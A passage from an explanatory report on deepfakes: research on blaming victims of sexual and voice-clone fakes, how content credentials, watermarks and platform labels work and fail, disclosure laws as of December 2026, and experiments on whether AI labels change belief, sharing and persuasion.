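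These figures show that harms with no known culprit are mostly deepfakes, but they don't establish what share of deepfakes have no known culprit. Measuring that share would require starting from all deepfake cases, including those like Pikesville, where the police eventually found the maker. The database is also not a representative sample, because it depends on what journalists find interesting, nearly all its reports are in English, and a handful of people submitted a large share of them.

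Incidents with no identified culprit made up 29% of those for which the database's editors had recorded a public response, three times their share of all incidents. In 2023, for instance, fake nude images of girls at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, were reportedly circulating among students. The police never recovered the images, which made it hard to trace whoever had made them. Parents organised and demanded action from the school, although the incident had happened in the summer and off its premises, so much of the pressure fell on an institution that people could identify. Such responses are some evidence against the idea that people blame the victim when the maker is hidden.

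People who fall for a fake can be blamed too. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), a paper on how people detect synthetic speech, says that when deepfakes do harm, responsibility often shifts to users, whom others see as not sceptical enough. In the Marquis case, the user would be the man who paid for the supplements, not the doctor.

### What people say when asked about blame

Sexual deepfakes are a sensible place to measure blame because viewers may fault the victim even if nobody thinks the image is real. They are also very common. Kirkpatrick cites a 2019 estimate that 96% of deepfake videos online were non-consensual pornography.

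In *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations* (2025), Eaton, Scott and colleagues surveyed 1,925 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Each participant saw one nude image of a Black, East Asian or white man or woman. The researchers explained that AI had generated the whole image, but asked participants to imagine that someone had taken a clothed photo from the person's social media page, used an app to "undress" them, and shared the result there.

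Participants then rated statements on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). Three statements measured blame of the victim for the image's creation, including that the person was "at least partly responsible" for it and shouldn't have posed for the original photo. Three similar statements covered its sharing. The statements about the perpetrator included that it was wrong to make the deepfake and that its maker was to blame for any harm.

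| Average rating (1 to 5) | United States | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim to blame for creation | 2.58 | 2.26 | 2.32 |
| Victim to blame for sharing | 2.71 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| Perpetrator responsible for creation | 4.16 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
| Perpetrator responsible for sharing | 4.26 | 4.52 | 4.51 |

People in all three countries held the perpetrator far more responsible than the victim, which is strong evidence against the general claim that audiences blame the person shown and let the maker off. But the victim, who had only posted an ordinary photo, still received average ratings about a third to two-fifths of the way up the scale, where 1 means no blame. Answers varied a lot, so the averages probably combine many people who hardly blamed the victim with a sizeable minority who blamed them quite a bit.

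Americans blamed victims more than the others did, held perpetrators less responsible and thought the victims less harmed. Eaton and colleagues mention that the United States had no national law against creating such images and is more conservative on some measures, but they say their study couldn't test either explanation. They had expected people to blame women more than men and Black victims more than others, but found neither. The victim's race did affect perceived harm in one case, as Americans thought such an image would hurt a Black woman less than an East Asian or a white woman.

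Men held perpetrators slightly less responsible than women did and saw less harm to victims. The paper reports no significant difference in how much men and women blamed the victim, but its averages for sharing (2.61 among men and 2.34 among women) look too far apart to be nonsignificant in a sample of this size.

The wording of the statements may have raised the scores. The third was roughly that people who post a photo give up control over it, and someone could agree with that as a gloomy remark about the internet without meaning to criticize the victim. All the statements about the victim were also worded so that agreement counted as blame, so participants who tend to agree with whatever they read would have looked like victim-blamers.

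Studies that measure blame more directly find much less of it. In *Celebrity status, sex, and variation in psychopathy*, Fido, Rao and Harper had 290 people in the UK read a short story. Taylor is attracted to Ashley but can't start a relationship with them, so Taylor makes a fake pornographic video of Ashley and shows it to friends. Ashley is a celebrity in some versions and a barista in others. Participants' answers to questions such as how much Ashley was to blame averaged about 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 7.

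In a second study, 364 people each read six stories in which "you" make the video of a celebrity, a close friend or a stranger on social media. Although the stories invited readers to take the maker's side, average victim blame ranged only from 1.44 to 1.84 across the different versions. Answers to the three blame questions were not very consistent with one another, so small differences between versions don't mean much.

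In the first study, people blamed the celebrity no more than the barista overall, and in the second they blamed the celebrity slightly less than the stranger, even though a star's face is everywhere and some people think abuse comes with the job. Men in the first study did think that the video harmed the celebrity less than the barista, by 0.8 points out of 7, while women made no such distinction. So a famous victim may get less concern from the public without getting more blame.

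### Belief in a just world

Melvin Lerner and Carolyn Simmons proposed one explanation for victim blaming in the 1960s: people like to believe that everyone gets what they deserve. An innocent victim threatens this belief. If Ashley did nothing wrong and this happened anyway, it could happen to anybody, including the person reading about it. It is more comfortable to decide that Ashley must have been careless.

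Fido and colleagues tested whether people who believe the world is fair blame the victim more. They measured the belief with eight statements such as "I feel that the world treats people fairly". Stronger belief went with more blame in both studies, but the link was weak. In the first, people whose belief was one standard deviation stronger blamed the victim only 0.15 standard deviations more. Antisocial tendencies, which the researchers measured with a psychopathy questionnaire, predicted blame better (0.26).

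The correlation is consistent with belief in a just world causing a little of the blame, but it can't show that it does. People who are harsh about others may be more likely to say that life is fair. To test the explanation, researchers would have to strengthen or threaten the belief and then measure whether blame changed. The explanation also doesn't fit the Pikesville case very well. Most of the people who were angry with Eiswert thought he had said the words, which is enough to explain their anger.

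### Why low blame can go with serious harm

The survey results are fairly reassuring, but some real victims have been harassed or fired over deepfakes of them. In April 2018 a pornographic deepfake of Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist, spread on WhatsApp and Twitter after she had criticised the ruling party. Strangers sent her messages asking her rates for sex. She went to hospital with anxiety and heart palpitations, and later said she had begun to censor herself. *Defamation in the time of Deepfakes* (George, 2024) also mentions a woman whose employer fired her after seeing a deepfake of her.

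George argues that courts should treat such videos as defamatory even if viewers know they are synthetic. She thinks the word "fake" describes only how someone made the video, and does little to change what it seems to reveal about the woman's private life. Lilian Stolk, one of the writers George disagrees with, thinks pornographic deepfakes of Emma Watson probably won't damage her reputation much, because everybody knows they are fake.

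They may both be right about different women. Millions of people already have an opinion of Watson, while a private individual may have one nervous employer, who could dismiss her without blaming her. Fido and colleagues note that victims of other kinds of image-based abuse have lost their jobs because employers feared for the organisation's reputation. A survey about blame would miss this kind of harm.

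Surveys of strangers also leave out anyone with a motive to blame the person shown. Many of the people who harassed Ayyub already disliked her politics, and the video gave them something to use against her whether or not they believed it. Others may believe a fake is real. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026), part of a continuing research project, found that the women's main fear was how quickly a fake could spread and pass for credible evidence.

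### What happens when a culprit becomes unavailable

A more basic limitation of the blame surveys is that they all give participants a maker to blame. Taylor has a name and a motive, and Eaton's questions mention the person who made the image. Viewers of a real deepfake usually know nothing about its maker. To test whether hiding the maker shifts blame to the victim, researchers would have to describe the maker to one group and not mention any maker to the other. Nobody seems to have done this.

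The closest experiment used mock jurors, though it was about a different missing culprit. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 Americans to divide the fault in civil cases involving generative AI. Each juror judged two of four cases. In one of the four, someone stages a fake kidnapping with a voice cloned from Mrs V's TikTok videos, and the scam succeeds because Mr V fails to check. Jurors could divide the fault by percentage among the couple, the company that offered the AI, the person who used it, and the AI system itself.

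Jurors assigned the AI no fault in three-quarters of the answers, but 69 of the 190 participants whose answers the researchers could use on this point gave it some in at least one case. Nguyen and colleagues then explained that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again without it. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to parties other than the company behind it, and in 40 of them part of it went to the victim.

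Much of the increase in the victim's share was probably arithmetic. If a juror takes 15% away from the AI and scales up everyone else's share so that the total is 100% again, the victim's share rises without the juror thinking any worse of the victim. In 13 of 95 answers, the victim's share rose by more than this rescaling would explain. So when one possible culprit becomes unavailable, some people do move part of the blame to the victim, but most don't. Only one of the four cases involved a cloned voice, and the missing party was an AI, so it is a guess that a missing scammer would have the same effect.

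Nguyen and colleagues wrote the kidnapping case so that the couple would deserve about 20% of the fault, and the jurors' average was close to that. But in one group of 44 jurors, only seven gave the couple between 1% and 20%. The other 37 must have given them either nothing or more than 20%, so the average represents very few of the jurors.

These jurors had some encouragement to blame the victim. Their training included the example of a pensioner who was legally at fault for publishing his Social Security number, and the case materials described how Mrs V's videos had made the cloning possible. The study shows that people will hold someone's posts against them when a lawyer or researcher presents the posts as careless. It is less clear whether they would do so unprompted. The study also treats the couple as one party, so its results can't separate the fault assigned for posting videos from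 the fault assigned for failing to check the call.

Some American states still follow an old rule called contributory negligence, under which victims who are even slightly at fault for their own loss generally recover nothing in a negligence case.

### Impersonated celebrities, executives and companies

When a fake costs somebody money, both the person who paid and the person impersonated may look like victims. Richards and colleagues found 44 incidents of attempted or successful scams in the database. Nearly all involved deepfakes, and many impersonated famous people. In one, scammers posing as the actor Brad Pitt spent 18 months courting a French interior decorator, who divorced her husband and sent $850,000 for Pitt's supposed kidney treatment. It would be strange to think that Pitt owed her the money, but some people might think that a rich celebrity should compensate a fan, or at least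 should have warned the public. Nobody seems to have asked people whether they think this.

Executives are in a more awkward position, because people already hold them responsible for how their companies run. IMD's *The deepfake CEO* (2026), an article from a Swiss business school, argues that protection depends on how chief executives shape behaviour and decisions under pressure. This is reasonable advice, since a cloned voice will work very well on staff who are afraid to question an urgent order from the top. But advice about prevention easily becomes an accusation after something goes wrong. The chief executive impersonated in the $243,000 British energy fraud had not made the call, yet a shareholder could fairly ask why one phone call was enough to move that much money. That complaint would be about the company's payment controls, and it would be equally valid if the caller had been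 a talented human mimic.

The main theory of how the public judges companies in trouble is situational crisis communication theory, developed by the communication scholar Timothy Coombs. It predicts that a crisis does more damage to a company's reputation the more responsible people think the company is. Coombs distinguishes crises in which the company is a victim, such as natural disasters and false rumours, from accidents and from preventable crises, such as managers breaking the law. The theory predicts that people will hold a victim only weakly responsible and a lawbreaker strongly responsible, and that a history of similar crises will increase the damage.

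A deepfake of a chief executive insulting customers is much like a false rumour, so the theory predicts that people will blame the company little once they know the truth. The company should say clearly that the clip is fake and explain what happened. But if this happens three times, people may start to think the company doesn't protect itself.

The theory sorts crises by what the audience thinks happened, and a successful deepfake deceives the audience about that. In January 2024 most people in Pikesville thought they had a preventable crisis, in which the school system had put a racist principal in charge of children. By the end of April the police were telling them that the recording was fake, which made it a victim crisis. The theory predicts what people will conclude in each case, but it explains much less about how completely they change their minds when the first account is corrected.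 Research on retracted accusations suggests that they may not do so fully.

No published experiment seems to have tested the theory on an organisation impersonated by a deepfake. A good one would show participants a clip of a chief executive saying something outrageous, then tell some that it was fake, some that it was genuine, and the rest nothing. It would also vary whether the company had been the target of an earlier fake, and ask separately about trust in the company, responsibility for the clip and whether the company should repay anyone who lost money. Participants might be more willing to demand repayment from a company than from an individual. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Valerie Hans in which civil jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals, though the jurors were also somewhat suspicious of people who claimed to have been injured.

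## What content credentials, watermarks and platform labels record

Unlike participants in the blame surveys, someone scrolling past a real deepfake learns at most that it is "AI-generated", and may have to tap twice to see that notice. The notice often depends on a record that the AI tool left in the file, and these records are easily lost.

### Content credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Software that follows the group's standard attaches a record called a manifest to the files it creates or saves.

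The manifest contains statements about the file. For a picture from an image generator, these typically name the program, give the time and classify the source as a trained AI model. If somebody then crops the picture in an editing program that also follows the standard, the program writes a second manifest that lists the crop and includes the first. Anyone inspecting the final file can trace it back through the recorded steps to the generator.

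If a manifest contained only statements, a forger could copy it from a genuine photograph to a fake. The standard prevents this by including a hash of the file in the manifest. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from the file's contents. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. Checking software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest, so a copied manifest fails the check.

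A cleverer forger would calculate the right hash for the fake and write a new manifest around it. To prevent this, the program that writes the manifest signs it with a secret key and attaches a certificate identifying the key's owner. Only the key's holder can produce the signature, which anyone can check using the certificate. Any later change to the manifest invalidates the signature.

The forger could still make his own key and a certificate in the name of a famous camera maker. Verification software therefore checks whether the certificate's issuer is on a list of trusted issuers. If it isn't, the software reports an unrecognised signer, even when the hash and signature are correct.

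The company that makes the software or camera normally signs the credentials, not the person using it. People can add their own names, but a man framing his boss wouldn't add his. If the cloning website Darien used had signed its output, the credentials would have named the website. This might still have helped Eiswert, because the police could have asked the company for its customer records while they were trying to get into Darien's phone. But someone added background noise to the Pikesville clip after generating it, and an ordinary audio editor would probably have dropped the credentials.

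Credentials are also easy to remove on purpose. They are stored in the file alongside the picture or sound, and the file still works normally without them. Missing credentials are therefore no evidence that a recording is genuine. As a backup, some companies hide an identifier, a kind of watermark, in the picture itself, so that checking software can look up a stored copy of deleted credentials.

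### Watermarks

Some watermarks are visible. For example, Snapchat puts a small ghost icon on images from its AI, according to the paper *AI Watermarking* (2026). The person who made the image can crop out the icon in seconds. A hidden watermark is harder to remove because it consists of tiny changes spread across the whole picture, recording or text.

In a simplified example of watermarking, a picture has a million pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 255. The company's secret key gives each pixel a plus or a minus at random. The generator makes each plus pixel one step brighter and each minus pixel one step darker, a change too small to see.

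The detector uses the same key to look for the pattern. It measures how far each pixel is from the picture's average brightness, reverses the sign for the minus pixels, and averages the results. In an unmarked picture, the pluses and minuses are unrelated to the content, so the values nearly cancel out. If pixels in a million-pixel picture typically differ from the average by 50, chance will produce a score of about 0.05 in either direction (50 divided by the square root of a million). In a marked picture, each value is 1 higher, so the score is about 1, or 20 times what chance typically produces.

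The company then has to choose a cut-off. At 0.25, the detector would wrongly flag about one unmarked picture in 3.5 million. A lower cut-off would catch more marked pictures that had been damaged, but cause more false alarms. If a maker crops the picture to 10,000 pixels, chance alone typically produces scores of about 0.5, so a score of 1 is no longer strong evidence of a watermark.

A detector with the wrong key gives a score near 0 even for a marked picture, because its pluses and minuses don't match the ones the generator used, so each watermark needs its own detector. If a company published its key, everyone could check for the watermark, but people making fakes could also subtract the pattern from them, or add it to genuine recordings to discredit them. So companies tend to keep the key secret and let people check files through a website or app.

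Real watermarks have to be more robust than this one, which would fail if somebody shifted the picture by a single pixel. Google's SynthID uses two neural networks trained together, one to add a pattern to the image and the other to find it after distortions such as cropping and compression. A text generator can watermark its output by slightly favouring words that the key picks out, which a detector then counts. A fake two-line message contains too few words for the count to be reliable.

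In September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues used four checking tools to look for signals in 17 files from ten AI tools (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). Google's checker found SynthID in four files, including an image from OpenAI and one from Runway, so finding SynthID doesn't show that Google's own tools made a file. Many AI tools have no detector that the public can use. In August 2026, the publication Indicator found detectors for only six of 13 companies and fooled all but one of the detectors.

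### What triggers a platform label

The simplest trigger for a label is disclosure by the uploader. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube require people to disclose realistic AI content, although Instagram's rule doesn't cover still images. X lets people label their posts but doesn't require it. Uploaders applied about 40% of the labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on Instagram and TikTok. Disclosure works for hobbyists and honest advertisers, but Darien would not have disclosed his use of AI.

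Platforms also apply labels, mostly after finding a signal in the file. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, studied the policies of 40 platforms and found nine that described looking for metadata or content credentials. Metadata is descriptive information stored with a file, and the simplest AI signal is an unsigned metadata field stating that AI made the file. Pinterest also uses classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise typical features of AI content. Platforms can label the output of their own AI tools without detecting anything.

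In May 2026 YouTube introduced an internal detection system that it has not described in detail. Uploaders can remove the labels this system applies, but not labels based on more reliable signals. This is a sensible protection for people whose genuine videos are mislabelled, but it also lets dishonest uploaders remove correct labels.

Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, examined about 153 million moderation decisions on "synthetic media" that platforms had reported to an EU database by April 2026. Platforms made 98% of these decisions on their own initiative, so user reports seem to matter little. They removed the content in about 85% of cases and labelled it in only 0.9%. The database contains only the decisions that platforms chose to report as synthetic media, so it can't show how often they label AI content in general.

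The labels viewers see vary. TikTok shows "Creator labeled as AI-generated" when the uploader has disclosed it and "Contains AI-generated media" when TikTok applied the label. Instagram puts "AI info" on some posts, but on others it only adds "Likely made with AI" to the description, which takes one or two taps to open. None of these labels refers to the person in the video. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that all labels on TikTok and X were visible without opening the description, compared with 82% on YouTube and 60% on Instagram.

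### One clip, from generator to repost

Suppose the maker had used Google's Gemini to generate the labelled clip that the mother saw of her children's headteacher, and Gemini hadn't refused. The Gemini video in the September test carried AI metadata, content credentials, SynthID and a visible mark, so the clip would have had all these signals when it was made.

A careful maker would then open the clip in an editing program, crop out the visible mark and replace the soundtrack with a voice cloned elsewhere. A program that follows the C2PA standard can record these changes. Other programs will probably save a new file without credentials, or leave the old manifest in place with a hash that no longer matches the file. SynthID would probably survive in the picture, but it would not cover the new soundtrack, which contains the insults.

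If the maker is lazy and uploads the original file instead, the platform can read the credentials when the file arrives. All four platforms in the test labelled everything from Gemini, so the mother sees a label.

The platform also processes the file, which often destroys the credentials. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their uploads again, most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checkers could find. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into downloaded files.

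Now another parent makes a screen recording for a group chat. The phone creates a new file with no link to the old manifest. The label was part of the app's display, so the recording includes it only if that part of the screen was in view, and anyone can crop it out later. SynthID might survive because its pattern is in the picture itself, but Rijsbosch and colleagues didn't test screen recordings. People in the group chat see what looks like an ordinary video. This is how the mother's friend could send her the same clip without its label on Wednesday.

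Finally, someone in the group posts the recording on a different platform. The platform's software looks for metadata and credentials and finds neither. A SynthID detector might still catch the clip, but none of the four platforms lists SynthID among its detection methods. The person posting it may believe it is genuine and so have no reason to disclose anything.

The maker could also have used a tool that adds no signal. The closest case in the September test was Luma, whose two files had a visible watermark but no machine-readable signal. Platforms still labelled two of the seven Luma uploads, one on Instagram and one on YouTube, so they must be able to detect AI without metadata. Someone who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer can avoid even the visible mark. The platform then has to rely on a classifier, or wait for someone to prove the clip is fake, as in Pikesville.

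### How much AI content platforms label

In the September test, the most recent independent audit, Rijsbosch and colleagues posted the 17 files on each platform from an empty account and checked for labels after 24 hours. YouTube accepted only the eight videos. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. Excluding Luma's files, which had no machine-readable signal, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads and missed about a third.

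Some of these failures are hard to excuse. TikTok lists C2PA credentials as one of its detection methods, yet it labelled neither of the two OpenAI files, which both had them. YouTube also lists them but missed videos from OpenAI and Grok. Platforms labelled only one of seven uploads from Kling, a Chinese generator that marks its files with a metadata field.

Earlier audits found lower rates. In October 2025, Indicator published 516 AI posts on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them, according to its *Tech platforms fail to label AI content*. In March 2026, it ran a second test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports labelling rates of 67% for LinkedIn and Pinterest, about half for YouTube and a third for TikTok. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. Whether a file got a label depended partly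 on the device used to upload it.

Some of these failures happened because companies mark files in different ways. Meta's AI used a metadata field defined by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not check that field, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*. By September, TikTok had labeled an image from Meta's AI. Instagram ranked worst in March and best in September, but the two tests used different generators, and 17 files are too few to show how much it improved.

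These experiments used files straight from the generator, with their signals intact. To study real posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 in August 2026 by searching for 15 topical words, such as "war", "trump" and "celebrity", and five AI-related ones, such as "madewithai". They examined a random 500 by hand and judged 75 to be deepfakes. Platforms had labelled only 14 of the 43 deepfakes that came from the topical searches (33%). With a sample this small, the true rate for such posts could be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly half. The deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

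The 33% labelling rate covers more than AI impersonation, because the researchers used the EU's definition of a deepfake, which includes realistic fakes of places, events and people who don't exist. They judged the pictures and used the sound only as supporting evidence, so they would probably have missed a cloned voice over genuine footage. They also counted a post as AI-generated only if they could see clear signs, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts carried a platform's AI label even though the researchers found no clear signs of AI in them.

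Labelling rates were generally much higher for posts found through AI-related searches. People who tag a video "madewithai" aren't usually trying to fool anyone, and are more likely to disclose the use of AI or leave the provenance signals in place. Across all the AI-generated or computer-rendered posts in the sample, 58% had a platform label or a visible mark. The rate is probably lower for malicious impersonations.

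### Disclosure duties in December 2026

Laws in the EU, California and China now require many AI companies to mark what their tools produce. The rules for platforms and uploaders have more gaps.

| Rule | Who must comply | What they must do | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of generative AI | Mark output in a machine-readable form | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market |
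| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake, except for personal, non-professional purposes | Visibly disclose that it is artificial | August 2, 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Makers of generative AI that is publicly accessible in California | Embed a hidden record and offer a free checking tool | August 2, 2026, with wider coverage since September 30 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Large online platforms | Detect and show provenance data, and not knowingly strip it | January 1, 2027 |
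| China's labelling measures | AI services, platforms and uploaders | Add visible and hidden labels, check uploads for them, and declare AI content | September 1, 2025 |

The EU's marking rule was due to apply to every provider from August 2, but an amendment signed in July (available on EUR-Lex) gave providers of existing systems another four months. That extension ended on schedule on December 2, and providers who don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Jarovsky (2026), *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The duty to disclose deepfakes started on time.

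California delayed the start of its AI Transparency Act by seven months from January 1, 2026, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025). The state rewrote the act weeks after it took effect. The rewrite removed a threshold that had limited the act to AI systems with more than a million monthly users, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The hidden record must give the provider's name, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier. Providers no longer have to offer users a visible label. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

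Neither the EU AI Act nor California's act currently requires platforms to label fakes. The EU's Digital Services Act mentions prominent markings as one way the largest platforms can reduce risks to society, but lets them choose their measures. California's platform duties start in four weeks. GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) gives text that forbids large platforms from knowingly removing standard provenance data when keeping it is technically feasible. This should cover C2PA credentials, which platforms often discarded in the September test.

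China's rules go furthest. Platforms there must check uploads for the hidden label and tell viewers when they find one, or when other traces suggest that AI made the content. Uploaders must also declare AI content, even when they post it for private reasons. In the EU, someone who fakes an ex-partner out of spite could probably claim the exemption for personal use. The EU rule does cover scammers, but they are unlikely to add a disclosure that would ruin the scam. California's act puts no duty on the uploader.

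### What a viewer can learn from each signal

Each of these laws asks whether AI made or altered something. The person impersonated needs answers to other questions as well.

| Question | Content credentials | Watermark | Platform label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was AI used? | Yes, if the tool recorded it and the record survives | Yes, if the matching detector finds it | Usually, but sometimes only on the uploader's word |
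| Which tool or signer? | Yes | Sometimes, as several companies may share a watermark | Occasionally |
| Who ordered it? | Only if that person chose to be named | No | No, only which account posted it |
| Did the person shown consent? | No | No | No |
| Did they say it? | No | No | No |

A "yes" in the table applies only when the signal is there. If a check finds nothing, AI may still have made the file.

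Information about how a file was made cannot establish whether the person shown consented or said the words. In July 2024 Jennifer Wexton, an American congresswoman whose degenerative brain disease had damaged her speech, used an AI clone of her voice to address the House of Representatives. The words were hers and she wanted people to hear them. An "AI-generated" label would be accurate for both her speech and the Pikesville recording.

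Whether a person said the words in a clip and whether they consented to it can have different answers. An actor may let a studio clone his voice for lines he never spoke. A campaign group might use AI to dub a politician's real interview into Spanish without asking her. She said those things, in another language, but didn't consent to the video.

Since December 2, the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Enforcers can use credentials or a watermark to identify the system that made an image, but they will need other evidence about consent. A person could in principle add a signed statement of approval to a manifest. As long as hardly anyone does so, a missing statement doesn't prove that the person didn't consent.

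## Whether labels change belief in a fake and blame for it

Sometimes a viewer does see the label. If the mother reads "AI-generated" under the clip of the headteacher, she may doubt that he said the words or decide not to share the clip. If the clip makes an argument, she may find it less persuasive. She may also think better of the headteacher, or worse of whoever made the clip, than she would have without the label.

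Researchers have run large experiments on how labels affect belief, sharing and persuasion, but they have seldom asked what viewers of a labelled fake think of the person in it or of its maker, which is what Eiswert would most want to know. The best evidence comes from research on American political adverts.

### Belief in the claim

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans a social media post with a misleading image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated. The images came from real posts and showed politicians, celebrities and religious leaders, among others. Some participants saw the post with a label, and others saw it without one.

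The researchers compared process labels, which describe how someone made an image, with harm labels, which warn that it could mislead. Process labels have to go on harmless AI pictures too, but they are much easier to automate because the platform doesn't have to decide which pictures are dangerous.

The first experiment, in October 2023, had 3,223 participants and used wording modelled on real labels and policies. The second, that December, had 4,356 participants and varied the wording more systematically. Its labels described the image as AI-generated, described it as "edited or digitally altered", or did not mention how it was made. Some also warned that the image could mislead people.

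Participants first said how likely they were to share or like the post. They then did an unrelated task to distract them from it before rating how much they believed its main claims. Labels lowered belief by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. The table shows the results for five of the labels.

| Experiment | What the label told viewers | Change in belief (standard deviations) |
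|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | AI generated the image | −0.14 |
| October 2023 | Someone altered, manipulated or fabricated it | −0.27 |
| October 2023 | Independent fact-checkers have reviewed it (headed "False") | −0.23 |
| December 2023 | AI generated it, and it could mislead people | −0.34 |
| December 2023 | Someone edited or digitally altered it, and it could mislead people | −0.28 |

These effects are small. If answers on the five-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.2, for example, the plain "AI-generated" label would lower the average by about a sixth of a point. That label had the smallest effect in the first experiment, and it is the one most like what viewers see on TikTok or Instagram. "Manipulated" had about twice the effect, probably because it implies that someone meant to deceive, whereas people also use AI to illustrate things that are true.

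Adding a warning about harm to a label about process helped, but the two messages together had clearly less effect on how credible participants rated the image than the sum of their separate effects. This makes sense, since someone who already distrusts a picture because AI made it has less trust left to lose.

AI labels also lower belief in text. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024), 4,976 people in the United States and Britain rated labelled headlines as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false. Participants seem to have assumed that AI had produced the whole story with nobody checking it, but they didn't take "AI-generated" to mean "false".

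In one experiment, though, a label made false claims more believable. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, asked 433 people in China to judge eight posts about food safety and disease, written by GPT-4 in the style of the social network Weibo. Half were accurate and half repeated rumours that experts had debunked. Some posts carried a red notice at the top that read "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI". The notice made the accurate posts less credible and the false ones more credible, the opposite of what Lin and Zhang had predicted.

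The choice of posts may explain part of this. In a pilot test, Lin and Zhang kept false posts that scored between 1.5 and 2.5 out of 5 for credibility, and accurate ones that scored above 3.5, so readers could already tell the two apart fairly well. A label that only made readers less sure of their own judgment would push both sets of ratings towards the middle, producing the same result. Lin and Zhang also note that Chinese audiences view AI more favourably than Western ones do, so some readers may have thought a health post from an AI was more likely to be right.

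If the first explanation is right, labels are most likely to backfire on fakes that hardly anybody believed without them. But a rumour about washing vegetables is very different from a recording of a man's voice, so this study doesn't show that labelling the Pikesville clip would have made more people believe it.

### Sharing

A label that lowers belief doesn't necessarily stop people sharing the post. In the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, labels reduced the stated likelihood of sharing by 0.15 standard deviations in the first and 0.11 in the second, about half to two-thirds of the effect on belief. Forgetting the label can't explain the smaller effect on sharing, because participants answered the sharing question first, while the label was fresh. Labels that described the image only as AI-generated tended to make little difference to what participants would do with the post.

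People share things for reasons other than believing them, such as finding them funny or expecting friends to have opinions about them. Someone who knows that a clip of a principal is fake may still send it to a colleague with the message "have you seen this?" This is mostly harmless unless the clip loses its label before it reaches the colleague's friends.

Other studies found larger effects. Altay and Gilardi's participants were less willing to share headlines labelled as AI-generated, whether the headlines were true or false. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two other studies which found that engagement can decline when a post carries an AI label. They point out that this gives honest uploaders a reason not to disclose, which is a problem for a system that depends heavily on disclosure.

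Most of these experiments measured what people said they would do. It would be better to know how often people on a real platform forward a labelled fake, and whether they add a remark defending the person in it.

### Arguments without a speaker

The clearest evidence that labels can fail comes from *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, by Gallegos and colleagues. In July 2024 they gave 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but they told some readers that the author was "an expert AI model", told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

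The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Readers who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than readers who saw no label, with a margin of error from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more. The label probably didn't change how much the messages raised support, though it might have reduced the increase by up to about a sixth. It also had no significant effect on how accurate readers thought the message was or whether they would share it. Excluding the few people who hadn't believed the label did not change the comparison with unlabelled messages.

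The finding on accuracy differs from Altay and Gilardi's. One likely reason is the word "expert", which platforms don't put on their labels. Gallegos and colleagues also asked GPT-4o for evidence and expert endorsement, and chose policies that few people had firm views on.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a large experiment with a nationally representative British sample, matches their results on persuasion but not on accuracy. Readers rated a policy description as less accurate when it was labelled and were less interested in the policy, but their support for it didn't change significantly. The label reduced perceived accuracy less when people were reminded beforehand that AI can write text. This might be because people who already have AI in mind learn less from the label, though the study wasn't designed to test that.

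These experiments are weak evidence about whether labels work against deepfakes, and weaker still about whether labels change blame. An argument for paying student-athletes is just as good if a machine wrote it, so a reader who learns that it came from GPT-4o can sensibly go on agreeing with it. A label on a recorded confession gives viewers a much better reason to change their minds, because the recording is worthless as evidence if the person who seems to confess never did.

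The policy messages also didn't include anyone's face or voice, so readers had nobody to blame wrongly, and the experiments couldn't show whether a label protects an impersonated person. If anything, labels should reduce belief in a fake recording more than they reduced support for a policy. But they may not do more for the reputation of the person in the recording, since viewers of the fake Pelosi speech mostly doubted it and still thought less of her.

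### The New York University study of political adverts

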